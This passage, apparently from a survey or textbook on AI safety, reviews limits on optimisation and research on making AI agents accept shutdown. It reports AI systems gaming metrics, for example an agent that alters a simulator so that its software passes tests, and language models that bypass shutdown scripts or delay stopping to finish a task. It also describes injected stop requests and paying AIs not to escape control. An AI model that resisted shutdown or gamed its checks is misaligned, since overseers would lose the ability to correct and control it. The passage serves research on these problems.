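drift = average, over the new model's outputs, of ln(new probability ÷ old probability)

If a model used to give an answer one time in 100 and now always gives it, its drift is ln 100, or about 4.6.

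Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation systematically in 2022. For best-of-n, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their result in this form, where K is the drift and the other letters are constants fitted to the data:

true reward = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K

As K grows, true reward rises to a peak and then falls, because the square-root term dominates when K is small and the last term dominates when K is large.

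*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning whose true performance fell almost from the start. Between steps 15 and 45, its average reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 questions, training changed 141 answers from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

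More human feedback makes a reward more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the large model's preferences between pairs of answers, then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 draws. The highest true quality they could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, doubling the possible gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

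They conclude that a developer should let the permitted drift grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller drift leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. But they found the peak in each experiment using the true score, which a developer training on human preferences does not have.

Models trained directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, deteriorate in a similar way as they drift, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

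### Satisficers: accepting enough

A satisficer's threshold is the simplest limit. It guarantees a good enough score by the system's own measure, however the system gets there.

Stuart Armstrong argues that nothing stops a satisficer from becoming a maximiser. If any plan reaches the threshold, a maximiser's plan does too. A satisficer can therefore meet its aim by rewriting itself as a maximiser or building one, and this may be the easiest way, since the new system does the remaining work. The argument assumes the satisficer can make such a change, and it shows only that the satisficing rule permits it.

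Alexander Turner has shown that satisficers also tend to seek power. In the earlier choice between a dead end on the left and a room with three places to stay on the right, an optimal agent turns left in 6 of 24 cases. Suppose a satisficer instead accepts either of the best two places and picks between them at random. In half of the cases the dead end is not among the best two, so the agent always goes right. In the other half it goes left half the time. Overall it goes left a quarter of the time, as often as the optimal agent.

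*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) generalises this reasoning. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to another. If one action can lead to more outcomes than another, such a rule favours that action under most goals. As with optimal agents, "most goals" means most rearrangements of a given goal.

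### Aspirations: hitting a target exactly

A satisficer can still maximise because its rule asks for "at least" a certain amount. Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed aspiration-based agents, which aim for an expected total equal to a target. Exceeding the target on average is then as much a failure as falling short. The basic method has three steps:

1. Using a model of the world, the agent calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from each state and after each action.
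2. It picks one action that would give the target or less and another that would give the target or more. It then chooses between them at random, with odds that make the average exactly right.
3. After seeing the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new range.

Suppose the agent should deliver an average of 2 units of water this week through a gate that works two times in three. If the gate works, the agent can release up to 4 units. Its expected delivery can be anything from 0 to 2.67 units, and the target of 2 is three-quarters of the way up that range. If the gate works, the new target is the same fraction of 4, which is 3 units. Two-thirds of 3 is 2, so the average delivery is still 2 units.

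The agent provably meets its target on average if the world model is correct, the task is finite and the initial target is within range. But it may do so through extreme behaviour. In the four-week drought, an agent with a target of 7 units could release all 10 with a probability of 0.7 and nothing otherwise. This averages exactly 7 units but kills the fish in 70 per cent of runs. The guarded plan also meets the target, but it releases 7 units and spares the fish.

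Many policies can meet the target, so the designer needs other criteria, such as low impact or low variance, to choose among them. Setting more targets can narrow the choice, and *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) extends the approach to several criteria at once.

The approach also assumes that the designer writes the decision rule and keeps it separate from what the system learns about the world. Language models do not fit this assumption, because training shapes their knowledge and their choices together.

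### Quantilizers: choosing at random from a trusted source

Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal, the quantilizer, limits optimisation without requiring the designer to define harm. It starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the decisions of human reservoir operators. The agent ranks these actions by expected score and keeps the best fraction q, weighting each action by how often the source takes it. It then picks at random from that fraction.

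Call the source's probability of taking an action P and the quantilizer's probability Q. Discarding everything outside the best fraction scales up the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so for every action

Q ≤ P ÷ q

Multiplying both sides by the harm an action does, which is zero or more, and adding over all actions gives

quantilizer's expected harm ≤ (1/q) × source's expected harm

If q = 0.01 and a plan drawn from the source has an expected harm of 0.001, the agent's expected harm is at most 0.1. Suppose the operators' records contain 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which kills the fish. The agent picks at random from the best 1 per cent, which is 10 plans. If the harmful plan is among them, the agent picks it one time in ten, while a maximiser picks it every time if it has the highest score. The limit of 0.1 holds however wrong the score is, and nobody has to know which plan is harmful.

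Best-of-n has a similar limit, because n draws can multiply the chance of any answer by at most n. In the example with three answers, four draws raised the chance of the bad answer from 2 per cent to just under 8 per cent.

The bound weakens quickly when an agent quantilizes at every step. With q = 0.01, each step can make an action up to 100 times as likely, so three steps can make a particular harmful sequence up to a million times as likely. An agent can avoid this by choosing a whole plan in a single draw. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so ranking them all soon becomes impossible. The bounds also add up across separate uses, so ten uses with a bound of 0.1 each have a bound of 1 on total expected harm.

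The guarantee also depends on a trusted source, and *Embedded Agency* leaves open where one would come from. People's actions may be safe only in familiar conditions, or only because the same person follows them through. If the operators have never faced a ten-week drought, their records provide little evidence about which releases are safe in one. A model trained to imitate the operators may also make harmful actions more likely than they were in the records, and the quantilizer can then multiply that added probability by up to 1/q.

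Choosing the cut-off is another difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies a related agent whose designer must supply a threshold, and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust it itself.

### Penalties on drift from a reference model

Developers of language models more often use a softer limit, which subtracts a penalty for drift:

objective = expected reward − β × drift

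The best policy for this objective multiplies each output's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The lower β is, the further the policy moves from the reference model towards high-reward outputs.

This penalises average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much each action's probability can rise. The difference matters when a reward is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. If errors of at least t occur with probability 1/t², an error of a million or more has a probability of one in a trillion. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1,000 to the expected reward but causes a drift of only about 0.02. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise it to at most one in 10 billion.

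If errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a drift of 0.02 can raise the average error by at most 0.2. This limit follows from an inequality that Aouad and colleagues use in their proof. Under that inequality, the average can change by at most the standard deviation times √(2K), where K is the drift.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast in 2024. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large ones become rare more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with very little drift but are no more useful than the reference model. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the best policy more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, but they warned that future sources of reward might not.

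A model can also be unsafe when its recorded drift is low. In the legal model, accuracy had already fallen to 33 per cent when the logged drift was about 0.007. Such logs often average over tokens, so the drift over a whole answer may have been much larger.

Another way to limit drift is to stop training early. *Reward Function Design* argues that this is too crude, because it halts all changes to a system's aims at once. Blocking only certain changes might work better, but the system would have to extend half-learned aims to new situations, perhaps in ways nobody intended.

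### When a very capable system pursues a fixed objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that some limit is essential for very capable systems. They consider objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieves them, and that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment.

In one example, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The measured results improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer could forbid both tricks, but there are too many others to list.

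An incompetent agent is much less dangerous than a capable one with the wrong objective. A robot with random settings falls over and lies there, but a highly capable robot with a random objective might rearrange the world to meet it. Marklund and colleagues therefore assume that a fully capable agent whose objective contains no information about the world or people's wishes achieves a far lower value than an agent whose policy uses no such information. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between those two values.

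Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe objective must contain. In the simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and

information needed ≥ (1 ÷ chance that a given outcome is attainable) × D

D measures how far the required chance of a safe result exceeds the proportion of outcomes that are safe. The first factor arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, so the objective has to identify a safe option for each of very many possible situations.

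Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the agent should reach a safe outcome at least half the time. D is then about 4 bits, and the objective needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a realistic coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

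The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to its value. People's preferences have much more structure. Someone who learns that the fish should survive at one reservoir can guess that they should survive at the next. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can still be enormous. They leave other forms of generalisation to future work. Whether their conclusion applies to a real system therefore depends on how much it can generalise from what people teach it.

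They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. If some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others, then some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than an uninformed policy, however little information the designer provides. The proof uses a drift penalty that keeps the agent close to the best uninformed policies. It shows that a useful setting exists, but not how to find it.

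The theorems do not cover agents that keep updating their objective as people respond. Marklund and colleagues see such updating as a possible way to reduce risk without limiting capability. The theorems also leave open whether the danger applies to systems that developers train for a limited time and then deploy without further learning, as is common today.

In a later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) refine what counts as a catastrophe. They compare the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent with the value of a simple course of events unrelated to people's preferences. If the first value is 100 and the second is 10, an agent that achieves 95 has done harm, but one that achieves 20 has undone eight-ninths of the 90-point advantage people started with.

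### Risk-averse AI

A system's attitude to risk also affects what it will do to reach its goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar of their own resources less than the one before. The aim is to guard against misaligned systems, whose goals differ from those their developers intended.

Developers could pay such a system to cooperate instead of trying to escape human control. But suppose it is indifferent to risk and thinks it has an even chance of taking over the universe. It would then want more than half the universe as payment. A risk-averse system would settle for far less. Forethought recommends this formula, where w is the system's wealth in dollars:

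utility = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α sets the degree of risk aversion. With α = 0.01, $394 is worth 0.98 and all the wealth in the universe is worth 1. Suppose the system sees a 50 per cent chance that rebellion would succeed and leave it with vast wealth, and a 51 per cent chance that people would pay it as promised. It cooperates for a payment of x dollars if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

The smallest whole-dollar payment that works is $394, or about 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. If the system put the chance of payment at 90 per cent, about $81 would be enough.

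A large enough payment can deter a system from rebelling if the system thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. Otherwise no payment works, so paying can't restrain a system that is nearly certain of winning. Forethought hopes that earlier, weaker systems could be paid to help align such a system.

Choosing α involves a trade-off. With α = 0.1, the system would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than take a 51 per cent chance of $394. With α = 0.000001, preventing rebellion costs about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be affordable for a very productive system.

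With this formula, a system's choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns, so trainers can tell which choice is correct without knowing its wealth. An ordinary reward can't build caution into the total return, but this proposal can leave the task reward unchanged because the caution applies to the system's own money.

Forethought acknowledges that caution can cause problems. A risk-averse system whose only goal was human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good but slightly raise the risk of disaster, or even take drastic action to rule out the disaster. Forethought therefore advises against combining this form of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.

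The main uncertainty is whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to an opportunity to seize power, which nobody can safely offer in training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, studied the smaller step of applying a general description of character to specific choices. They described a risk-averse character in a few sentences and trained four open models to behave as if those sentences were always in their instructions. After training, both Gemma models behaved roughly as they did when given the description directly, while the two Qwen models improved much less.

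On questions in unfamiliar formats, the best trained versions of the Qwen models chose the intended option 90 and 95 per cent of the time. Models trained on the original test's format chose it 46 to 57 per cent of the time. But the larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question that tested its exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which is an unwanted side effect for a designer who values resilience over speed.

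Existing models are much less cautious than the proposal requires. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 per cent of a gamble's expected value to avoid it at the lowest stakes, and about 15 per cent at $10 million. An agent with α = 0.000001 would accept about $693,000 in place of an even chance of $20 million or nothing, giving up 93 per cent of the gamble's $10 million expected value. The models' caution rose with the stakes, as it should, but this means that tests with small sums can be a poor guide to how a model will handle large ones.

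### What the limits cost, and whether competition removes them

How much performance a system loses by optimising less depends on how rare the best actions are. The table shows the average score of a quantilizer's choice, in standard deviations above the trusted source's average, when the scores of the source's actions follow a normal distribution.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Largest possible increase in expected harm |
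|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 times |

Going from the second row to the last nearly doubles the score but allows 10,000 times as much harm. For routine work such as running a reservoir, there is little reason to go that far. But if only one in a billion of the source's designs is a successful drug, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 succeeds at most once in 10 million attempts, which removes most of the reason for using a powerful system.

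Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worth its drawbacks, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere. Limiting only how far ahead the agent plans is more selective. Farquhar and colleagues, whose work the paper cites, trained language-model agents on short-term results and an overseer's approval of each step. Outcomes beyond a fixed time did not affect training, so the agents had no incentive to set up tricks for later. This prevented multi-step reward hacking, but the agents' long-term plans could only be as good as the overseer's judgement of them.

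Competition threatens some limits more than others. Developers have a commercial reason to limit drift when too much of it makes a model visibly worse, as happened with the legal model, but less reason when the harm is rare or delayed, or falls on someone else. A quantilizer is especially vulnerable because its owner can improve its results immediately by lowering q, while the extra risk may not show for years.

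Risk aversion might survive competition better because the payments to AI systems are small. Forethought estimates the minimum payment at about 0.1 per cent of what leading developers charge for their best models. A hedge fund might still prefer a trading system that isn't risk-averse. Forethought suggests designing the system's pay so that it takes the risks its employer wants, as funds already do with human traders.

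## Making the system finish and stop

A system that optimises gently can still carry on after its job is done. Three separate problems are getting it to recognise that the task is complete or impossible, leaving it no reason to continue after that, and ensuring that it lets people switch it off at any time. Suppose the reservoir agent has an order for 30 units of water. It may keep releasing water after the farms have all 30 because its meter reads too low. Even with an accurate meter, it may check the delivery over and over. It may also lock the control room halfway through the order so that the operators can't interrupt it.

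### A bounded goal with unbounded effort

An agent that earns 1 point for a full tank, and nothing for extra water, has a bounded goal. Suppose it has filled the tank and is 99 per cent sure that the tank is full. If there is a shortfall, each further check has an even chance of finding and fixing it, so the agent's doubt halves every time.

| Check | Doubt afterwards | Gain | Gain minus a cost of 0.001 |
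|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.00125 | 0.00025 |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.000625 | −0.000375 |

If checks carry no penalty, each one adds something and the agent never stops, even though all the checks after the third add only 0.00125 points in total. A penalty of 0.001 points per check makes the agent stop after three. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warn of the same problem in *Corrigibility*. An agent ordered to keep its own off switch working "at all costs" might use valuable resources verifying it again and again.

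Discounting can replace a penalty for checking. If the agent gets its point only when it declares the job finished, and each check delays that point by one step with γ = 0.999, it again does best to stop after three checks. But if it earns a point for every step at which the tank is full, checking doesn't delay any reward, so discounting gives it no reason to stop.

The weak point, as with the reservoir's extra outlets, is that the designer has to penalise every kind of effort. If the penalty covers only gauge readings, the agent phones the farmers for ever. It could also install more sensors or run copies of itself to reread the data. An impact penalty might discourage the extra sensors, but rereading the same data a million times changes very little in the outside world. The size of the effort penalty also has to suit the reward. If a full tank earns 1,000 points, a penalty of 0.001 per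 check allows 13 checks.

A satisficer that needs only 99.9 per cent confidence could stop after four checks, but its rule also allows a fifth. A designer can instead impose a fixed external limit, such as an hour of work. However, an agent that still gains from checking also gains from getting round the limit.

### Why a maximiser avoids shutdown

Before its first check, the tank agent's expected gain from three checks is 0.00875 points, or 0.00575 after a total effort penalty of 0.003. Being switched off would forfeit that gain, so the agent scores better by blocking the switch if doing so loses it less than 0.00575 points. After the third check it has nothing left to gain, so shutdown no longer lowers its expected score. Penalising effort therefore removes the incentive to block shutdown once the job is done, but not while the agent is still working.

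Soares and colleagues point out that an agent can have an incentive to avoid shutdown without any desire to survive, since staying on helps with almost any goal. For the same reason, it has an incentive to stop people from changing its goal, even if it understands that they meant to give it a different one.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) applies the reward-swapping argument of Turner and colleagues to goals an agent learns in training. Suppose the agent meets an unfamiliar situation in which it can either shut down or reach one of many states it can revisit. If γ is high enough, most of the reward functions that fit the training favour staying on, because the agent can return to such a state and collect its reward repeatedly.

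*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects that the argument assumes all those reward functions are equally likely, as if training taught an agent nothing about new situations. Current models do generalise. In Thorstad's example, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake either. The theorem shows that training alone does not rule out resistance, but it does not realistically estimate how often resistance will occur.

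### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. This doesn't prevent betrayal, because the AI can first take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the detonation instead.

Soares and colleagues studied a version with a shutdown button. The agent has a normal score that applies if nobody presses the button and a shutdown score that applies if somebody does. Suppose the reservoir agent's expected score is 20 points from normal work and 5 from shutting down. Locking the control room cuts the chance of shutdown from 50 to 10 per cent, which raises the agent's expected score by 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. If shutdown earns 30 points instead, the agent scores more when people press the button, so it may misbehave until they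 do. A shutdown score of exactly 20 avoids both problems, but only until heavy rain raises the expected score from normal work to 25.

The remedy is to recalculate the payment for each action the agent considers:

score if pressed = shutdown score + expected normal score if not pressed − expected shutdown score if pressed

On average the two shutdown terms cancel, so the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any of its normal score to change the chance of a press. They also prove that it shuts down when someone presses the button, but they found serious defects too.

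The agent has no reason to keep the shutdown mechanism working. Suppose it writes software for construction machines, and it would need an extra minute to make them halt when someone presses the button. It won't spend that minute, however dangerous the runaway machines would be, because the formula fully compensates it for the lower shutdown score.

The agent can also gain by arranging for the button to be pressed when it gets a bad result. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5 points. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, then whenever nobody has pressed the button, the coin has landed heads. The expected normal score without a press is therefore 10, and the formula gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button, so it gets 10 points either way. An agent that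 can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage after any bad result, so that people press the button.

Arbital's encyclopedia-style article *Utility indifference* describes a variant in which the agent treats the chance that the button is pressed as fixed at 25 per cent. The agent then acts as if it could get a 75 per cent chance of winning a lottery by buying a ticket and committing to press the button if the ticket loses.

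A safe shutdown is also hard to define. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it immediately stopped controlling the machinery, but dismantling everything first could keep it active for days.

### Other ways to remove the incentive

Some learning methods do not train an agent to avoid interruptions. Q-learning estimates the value of a state from the best action available there, so an interruption does not teach the agent that the state before it was bad. Policy gradient methods lack this protection. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Leike and colleagues found that an agent trained with a form of Q-learning allowed shutdown, while one trained with A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist it.

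*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down, so that it does useful work only as a means to being shut down. If it escapes control and reaches its own off switch, it presses it and does no further harm. Thornley and colleagues object that such an agent might misbehave deliberately to provoke a shutdown, or do serious harm to make sure nobody could switch it back on. They also doubt the simpler idea of an agent that prefers to shut down after a set time, because there may be no period both long enough for useful work and short enough to be safe.

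Another approach is to make the agent treat a shutdown request as evidence about what people want. Thorstad favours this explanation of how a well-behaved agent would respond, and compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something but drops it when told to. But this works only if the agent cares about what people want, and a method for preventing resistance is most needed when training has failed to make it care.

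### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes a method meant to work even if an agent has learned the wrong goal. The method would train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is one possible run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. The reservoir agent could prefer whichever of two 50-week runs delivers more water, but it would have no preference between a 50-week run and a 60-week run, however much more water either delivered.

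"Preference" here describes only behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always picks it, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. An agent that gives every trajectory a score can lack a preference only when two scores are exactly equal, and adding a point to either score creates a preference. Thornley's agents keep choosing at random after such an improvement. A person might similarly pick at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. Such preferences violate completeness, one of the five conditions that a Markov reward requires.

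Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between lengths will not give anything up to make one of them more likely, a property Thornley calls neutrality. This is a reply to the worry that an agent that picks at random between lengths would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's reasoning is that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will shut down. Every length keeps some probability whatever the agent does, so resisting only shifts probability between lengths. Similarly, someone who really doesn't mind which flavour a spinning wheel selects won't pay a dollar to bias the wheel.

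In Thornley's main example, a badly trained agent cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it gives up one paperclip but is much more likely to get a second step of work.

| Choice | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 90%) | 3 (probability 10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 10%) | 2 (probability 90%) | 1.8 |

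An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the choices separately for each length of time it might run, and it allows shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip at both lengths. This argument works only if resistance uses up some resource, such as time, energy or computing power, which Thornley expects in almost all situations.

A neutral agent can still invest for the long term. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first choice is better if shutdown comes early and the second if it comes late, so neutrality alone doesn't determine which the agent chooses. Thornley therefore adds a rule under which the agent maximises expected value while ignoring how its actions affect the chance of early or late shutdown. If the two cases have equal weight, taking the money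 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

### The DReST reward

Ordinary training tends to produce an agent that always picks the best-paid length. Thornley and colleagues designed a reward that pays less for repeating a length, which they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without any memory of earlier rounds. In their gridworlds it collects coins before time runs out, and it can press a button that delays the end. A coin of value c earns

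reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the current round, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and k is the number of lengths available. The most the agent could collect in a run of this length is m, and λ is a number between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m gives a perfect short run and a perfect long run the same reward at the start, even if the long run offers far more coins. The first factor then gives a higher reward to whichever length the agent has chosen less often. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long run in the first two rounds. In the third, a perfect long run earns 0.9 points and a perfect short run earns 1.11.

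Because the agent can't remember earlier rounds, it can't alternate between lengths. Over 32 perfect rounds, always choosing the same length earns about 15.9 points, while tossing a fair coin each time earns about 32.7 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected total randomises fully and collects as much as possible within each length.

They measure usefulness as the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. They measure neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length, a measure of randomness that equals 1 if the agent picks between two lengths with equal probability and 0 if it always picks the same one.

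The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in December 2025. Each agent trained in a single gridworld for 131,072 rounds. In one gridworld, a round lasts four steps, or eight if the agent presses a button. The ideal agent presses it half the time, collecting a coin worth 2 in short rounds and one worth 3 in long rounds. Agents trained with DReST learned to be useful and neutral, and needed few extra rounds compared with agents trained on an ordinary reward.

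### Larger agents and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested whether the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar settings. They used two standard methods, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 gridworlds, many of them rotated or shifted copies of the same designs. They then tested the networks on 200 gridworlds with new designs. An expanded version of the study also fine-tuned two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 written questions. Each question offered a good and a bad short run, and a good and a bad long run. The test questions involved new kinds of task.

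| Agent | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79 per cent of the time. Before training, Qwen's probability of choosing the long runs was 99.5 per cent and Llama's was 78.9 per cent. Afterwards, both were close to 50 per cent. On new gridworld designs, the DReST agents were 11 per cent (PPO) and 18 per cent (A2C) more useful than agents trained on an ordinary reward, but the ordinary-reward agents did better on the designs used in training. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly kept the DReST agents from memorising particular layouts.

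A harder test used 500 questions unlike those in training. The models could lower the chance of an early shutdown, which, as in the paperclip example, raised the average score but lowered the score for each possible length. Training cut Qwen's average probability of choosing this option from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which it was the model's most likely answer fell from 59 to 1 per cent for Qwen and from 53 to 0 per cent for Llama.

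Nobody had trained the models on such questions, so this is evidence that random choice between lengths in training can generalise to neutrality. But neutrality requires an agent never to give something up for a longer run, and a model that samples its answers would still do so in 30 or 23 per cent of cases. Llama also overgeneralised, becoming reluctant to influence the time of shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every length. In an earlier experiment, training reduced how often a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer from 91 to 47 per cent. All of these experiments used multiple-choice questions, which are much easier to control than an agent with real tools.

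### Objections to neutral agents

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to a money pump, a series of trades after which it has paid for something it could have had for free. An agent might complete its preferences to protect itself, and so lose its neutrality. Thornley replies that the agent can instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers consider such behaviour irrational, but a designer only needs to be able to train it.

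A neutral agent could also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of the only off switch. Thornley proposes providing several ways to switch the agent off, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. The agent might also create helpers that resist shutdown. Exact copies would be neutral too, and Thornley argues that producing capable helpers without neutrality would require a training process that people could watch for. This safeguard depends on people monitoring the agent well enough to notice such training.

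Another difficulty arises if the agent treats its survival as evidence of its power. Suppose an agent that resisted shutdown and stayed on would then expect to make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resisting would yield fewer paperclips if shutdown came early (0 against 1) but more if it came late (10 against 3), so neutrality would no longer rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put very little into resisting. In Thornley's example, such an attempt raises the chance of staying on from 10 to 10.01 per cent. This reply is less reassuring for a very capable agent, which might need few resources to succeed.

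Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality makes agents less productive. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, a neutral agent that chooses each equally often collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. The neutral agent still gets a usefulness score of 1, because the measure compares each run only with others of the same length. The language models' scores of 1.00 therefore don't show that neutrality doesn't reduce productivity.

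Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. They chose it because an agent that always picked the longer run would have a preference about when it shuts down. Thornley expects the loss to be small outside such games, where agents rarely choose exactly how long they run and can still make long-term investments. But some loss would remain. A neutral reservoir agent would not buy itself a backup battery before a storm, even if the farms needed the agent to keep running. The operators would have to buy the battery or give the agent a reason to value following an order to buy it.

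Neutrality also doesn't make an agent finish. If checking carries no penalty, a neutral agent whose goal is a full tank keeps checking until someone switches it off. It still needs a penalty for effort and a reliable way to tell that the tank is full.

### Whether language-model agents stop

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut the model down. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) bypassed the script and continued in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A separate team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.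 Much of the resistance may therefore have come from conflicting instructions, since the models had also been told to finish the problems.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting requests to stop into recorded work sessions. The sessions came from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from real conversations between developers and coding agents. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. Over 63,000 tests, they failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions.

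The researchers also ran the benchmark tests without signatures. In another test, they hid a request to stop inside a file or query result that the agent read. An agent should ignore such a request, because anyone could have planted it.

| Model (Terminal-Bench) | Failed to comply, with signatures | Failed to comply, without signatures | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
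| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for anyone else. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable suspicion, and a signature check reduces that resistance for most models. But suspicion does not explain every failure, since 61 per cent of those in the developer sessions came after the agent had verified the signature.

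Unfinished work was a common reason for not stopping. In 12 to 26 per cent of failures, depending on the set of sessions, models wrote that the task came first, and in 5 to 14 per cent they wrote that they had nearly finished. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent over the course of the sessions. Kimi K3 confirmed that one shutdown request was genuine but asked for a delay because it had not yet submitted a completed fix. After a warning that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

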